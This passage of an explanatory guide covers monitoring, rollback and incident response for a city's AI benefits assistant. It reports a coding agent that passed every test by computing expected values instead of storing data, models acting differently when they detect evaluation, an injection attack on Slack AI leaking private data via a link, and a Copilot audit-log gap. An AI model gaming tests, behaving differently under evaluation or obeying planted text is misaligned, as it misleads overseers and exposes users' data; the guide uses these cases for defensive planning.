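VentureBeat's respondents chose to take part, so their answers don't represent companies in general. Even a random sample of 157 would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. A bigger problem is that the surveys counted companies rather than products. If each product had a 5% chance of failing like this, a company with 14 products would have about an even chance of at least one failure. A company that monitors its products carefully will also know about more failures than one that doesn't.

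The surveys support the claim that companies commonly have an AI product fail after it passes its tests, but they don't show that the city's assistant has a 50% chance of failing. A city that plans a release should expect to need a way to reverse it.

*One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) gives an extreme example that the computer scientist Ion Stoica described at a conference. A coding agent made a simple database about six times faster, and it passed every test. But the database had stopped storing data. The test data followed a pattern, so the agent had written a program that calculated the expected values instead.

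Stoica and colleagues distinguish two gaps that let this happen. The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and the requirements they write down; nobody had written that the database must store whatever users give it. The model gap is the difference between test conditions and real use, where data doesn't follow a convenient pattern. The benefits assistant could have both gaps. Perhaps nobody wrote that it should tell residents to keep paying rent while they wait for a decision, and perhaps the test questions were all complete sentences, while residents send three short messages in a row.

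Some models also behave differently during tests. Researchers at Microsoft found that when models trained to reason detected an evaluation, they were more likely to comply with harmful requests that seemed hypothetical or free of consequences. Tests would make such a model look less safe than it is, but the city can't assume that tests always overstate the risk.

### Monitoring the answers

Ordinary software monitoring tracks whether a service is running, how fast it responds and whether it reports errors, so it doesn't detect a confidently wrong answer about lodgers. In the June survey, 51% of organisations monitored only whether their agents were functioning, and 23% automatically checked whether the answers were right.

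Some faults also develop slowly. InfoQ's *AI in Production* (2026), an account of a panel discussion, mentions "embedding drift" as one cause of significant errors. Many search systems convert each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. If developers replace the program that creates the embeddings but don't convert the old passages again, searches may miss those passages without producing an error message.

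The city can combine several ways of checking its answers:

1. Officers score 50 random answers a day. Over a month, that is 1,500 answers, enough to estimate the error rate.
2. A model judge reads every answer. At full traffic, the judge from the earlier example would flag about 150 a day, of which about 51 would be bad.
3. Residents can report an answer with a button. Phone officers also ask callers whether they used the assistant, because a resident who believes a wrong answer won't press the button.
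4. The software counts refusals and searches that find no passage. A sudden rise in either suggests that something has changed.

The judge could also check answers before residents see them. If it replaced each flagged answer with the housing office's phone number, it would stop about 51 of the 64 bad answers a day. It would also remove 99 good ones, raising the share of unhelpful answers from 11% to about 14%, still within the pass mark of 15%. This check would briefly delay every answer and add the cost of running a second model.

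Google also monitors social media and reports from trusted partners. The city's best partner is probably the tenants' group, which will hear from people who have received a demand for money and don't know that the assistant caused their mistake.

The city should compare scores weekly at first, and immediately after any change. At the software company ServiceNow, product managers check their AI features against set thresholds every quarter, according to navdeepgill, an employee who described the process in December 2025. Serious defects can get a fix sooner. But a quarter between checks would be too long for a service like the regulated chatbot whose error rate more than doubled in six weeks of document updates.

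### How a rollback works

A rollback replaces a faulty version with an earlier one. For each approved version, the pipeline keeps the model's exact name, the system prompt, the filter settings and the code. A website setting determines which version receives new questions. To roll back, the officer on duty changes that setting, asks a few test questions and tells the phone staff what happened. This should take minutes. OpenAI, whose service is far larger, needed about a day to restore the old GPT-4o.

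On 1 March 2027 there will be no earlier version to restore, so the city's fallback is a page with links to the official documents and the housing office's phone number. The team should build and test this page before the first resident uses the application.

Rollbacks become harder once the documents have changed. If benefit rates go up on 1 April and the city restores everything from March, the assistant will give the old rates again. If the city restores the March prompt but keeps the April documents, the assistant will be running an untested combination. It is safer to close the assistant for an hour while the pipeline tests that combination. The model supplier may also have retired the old model, so the team needs to confirm regularly that the version it plans to restore still runs.

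Any officer on duty should be able to shut down the assistant without asking permission, but only the head of housing should be able to restart it after a serious fault. An unnecessary shutdown would inconvenience residents for a few hours, but if officers have to find a manager first, a wrong deadline might stay on the website all weekend.

A rollback doesn't help residents who have already read the wrong answer. If a later version submits forms, it won't withdraw those forms either.

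### Responding to an incident

An incident playbook sets out in advance what staff should do when something goes wrong and who is in charge. In 2025 Microsoft wrote formal AI incident playbooks on 13 topics, and its security, product and legal teams practise using them in exercises.

Suppose a caller tells an officer that the assistant gave her two months to appeal, when the rules allow one. The city's playbook might continue like this:

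1. The officer saves the conversation and marks it as serious, because a resident could lose a legal right.
2. The duty manager switches off answers about appeals. Residents who ask now see text written by a lawyer.
3. Staff search the log for other answers that mention a deadline, and find seven with the same mistake.
4. The city contacts those residents. It also announces that it will accept late appeals from anyone whom the assistant misled.
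5. The developers find the cause, and the team adds the case to its permanent tests.
6. The head of housing decides whether to turn the answers back on.

Step 4 is easy during the limited release because the city knows whom it invited. After general release, most users will be anonymous, and the city can reach them only through the announcement.

Reports also take time to sort. Microsoft's security response centre received more than 11,000 submissions in 2025, and over 600 became full AI safety or security cases. In its breakdown of cases, 28% turned out not to be vulnerabilities, while 13% involved harm from AI. Microsoft doesn't report how long it took to fix the real problems, which would measure its response better than the number of playbooks.

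### The gap in Copilot's audit logs

Investigators depend on logs, which can be incomplete. Outside researchers discovered that attackers could use Copilot to open files without creating an entry in the Unified Audit Log, the central record of what users and administrators do in Microsoft 365. An organisation that searched this log for stolen files would have found nothing suspicious.

Microsoft had captured the activity in a separate logging system. It searched more than 90 million security logs there to identify customers the problem might have affected. It found no evidence of harm to customers and no confirmed case of an attacker using the weakness. It then fixed the audit log.

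This is reassuring only if the second system recorded everything that mattered, and the public has only Microsoft's account of that. Microsoft doesn't state how long the gap existed or whether anyone besides its own staff looked at the results. Still, the company could not have investigated without a second record.

The city can test its own log with a simple program that sends the assistant ten known questions each morning, then checks that all ten appear in the log with the passages retrieved and the version that answered. The team should also compare the number of conversations in the log with the number of requests the website received, to check for missing records. New York's accuracy figures left out questions that the city hadn't recorded.

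### Changes that should reopen the review

An approval loses its value when the product no longer matches the evidence. The city can list the changes that require new checks, and decide for each one how much to repeat:

| Change | Example | What the city repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier retires the current version | Every test, with new officer labels to calibrate the judge; the head of housing approves |
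| System prompt | A new line about appeals | The pipeline's tests; an officer approves |
| Documents | New benefit rates | Retrieval tests, after officers update the approved answers |
| Tools | The assistant can submit a form | Impact assessment, threat model, security and legal reviews, then another limited release |
| Users | The page opens to a neighbouring city's residents | Risk level, fairness tests and a check that the documents apply to them |
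| Purpose | The assistant estimates payments | Everything, starting with the intended use and the legal category |

Kota recommends that each test's record list the changes that require a rerun. In one example, the tester puts an invented secret in a private document and an instruction in a public one, then asks a question that might retrieve both. The secret must not appear in the answer, in a link or anywhere else outside its permitted place. Kota would rerun this test after a change to the model, the search index, the access rules or even the component that displays answers.

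Changing how answers are displayed can create a security risk, as researchers at the security firm PromptArmor showed. In a controlled attack on Slack AI, text in a public channel caused the assistant to put private information into a link. Slack issued a fix and said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customers' data.

The assistant's purpose can also change without any decision by the city. Landlords might start using it to find out when they can evict a tenant, or housing officers might use it on claims. Officers who read the daily sample should therefore record unexpected uses as well as wrong answers. Several small edits can together make a large change, even if each one passes its tests. The approval should expire after a year at most, so that someone reads the whole impact assessment again.

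### The cost in privacy, money and attention

Officers who monitor the system read what residents write about their debts, illnesses and families. The team can remove names and account numbers first, but a neighbour might still recognise a mother of four whose kitchen burned down last week. The city should tell residents that staff read some conversations, limit who can read them, and delete the text sooner than the scores.

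The privacy reviewer required the city to delete the logs after 30 days. If residents have a month to appeal, someone who relied on a wrong deadline may discover the mistake just after the city has deleted the proof. The city could let residents save a copy of each answer. It could also keep conversations that are part of a complaint until it has settled the complaint.

At full traffic, officers would read 50 random answers and about 150 flagged ones a day. That is ten hours of work every day of the week, or about €146,000 a year at an assumed €40 an hour. The city could save money by reading only ten random answers a day, but after a month it would know only that the error rate was between about 0.5% and 3.4%. It should include the cost of monitoring in the first budget, while it can still hire more phone staff instead.

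Keeping officers attentive is harder, because an officer who reads two good answers for every bad one may start to approve answers from habit. The city can measure this by mixing in some answers it knows are wrong and counting how many the officers miss.

Software teams have a similar shortage. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. In it, 45% named code review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and nearly half said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code that those agents had written. The survey's sponsor sells AI code review, so it had an interest in the first result.

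Removing the human reviewer saves time but may let more faults through. Kota reports that in VentureBeat's October survey, the 24% of respondents who let agents change live systems without human review reported far more failures that testing had missed. These respondents may also release more changes, which would produce more failures even with human review. Opinion seems to have moved towards keeping people involved. Plumb reports that among respondents whose organisations had agents, the share expecting to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42% between July and August, although the two surveys had different respondents.

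### When monitoring excuses an early release

The most serious objection to limited release followed by monitoring and review is that it gives organisations a reason to release products too soon. If a team can always fix faults later, a manager under pressure will ask why it should test for another month. Mayor Adams made roughly this argument in defence of New York's chatbot, but the people affected by its mistakes had not agreed to take part in a test.

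Monitoring is still justified despite this objection, because some faults appear only in real use and would remain if the city never looked for them. But the objection does mean that the city should use a limited release only to look for problems it couldn't have found earlier, such as in how residents respond to follow-up questions. It shouldn't use one to find out whether Spanish answers are accurate, since a Spanish-speaking officer can establish that with 200 questions, without risk to anybody.

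The residents who take part should also get something in return for the risk. The invitation can explain that the assistant is still being tested and give a direct phone number for an officer. The city can promise that nobody will lose money or a right to appeal because they followed one of the assistant's answers. That promise could be expensive, which gives the housing department a financial reason not to start too early.

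The last protection is an expiry date. New York's chatbot stayed in beta for more than two years because nothing forced anyone to decide whether to keep it running. The benefits assistant should shut down automatically on the evening of 12 April 2027 unless the head of housing has signed a new approval.
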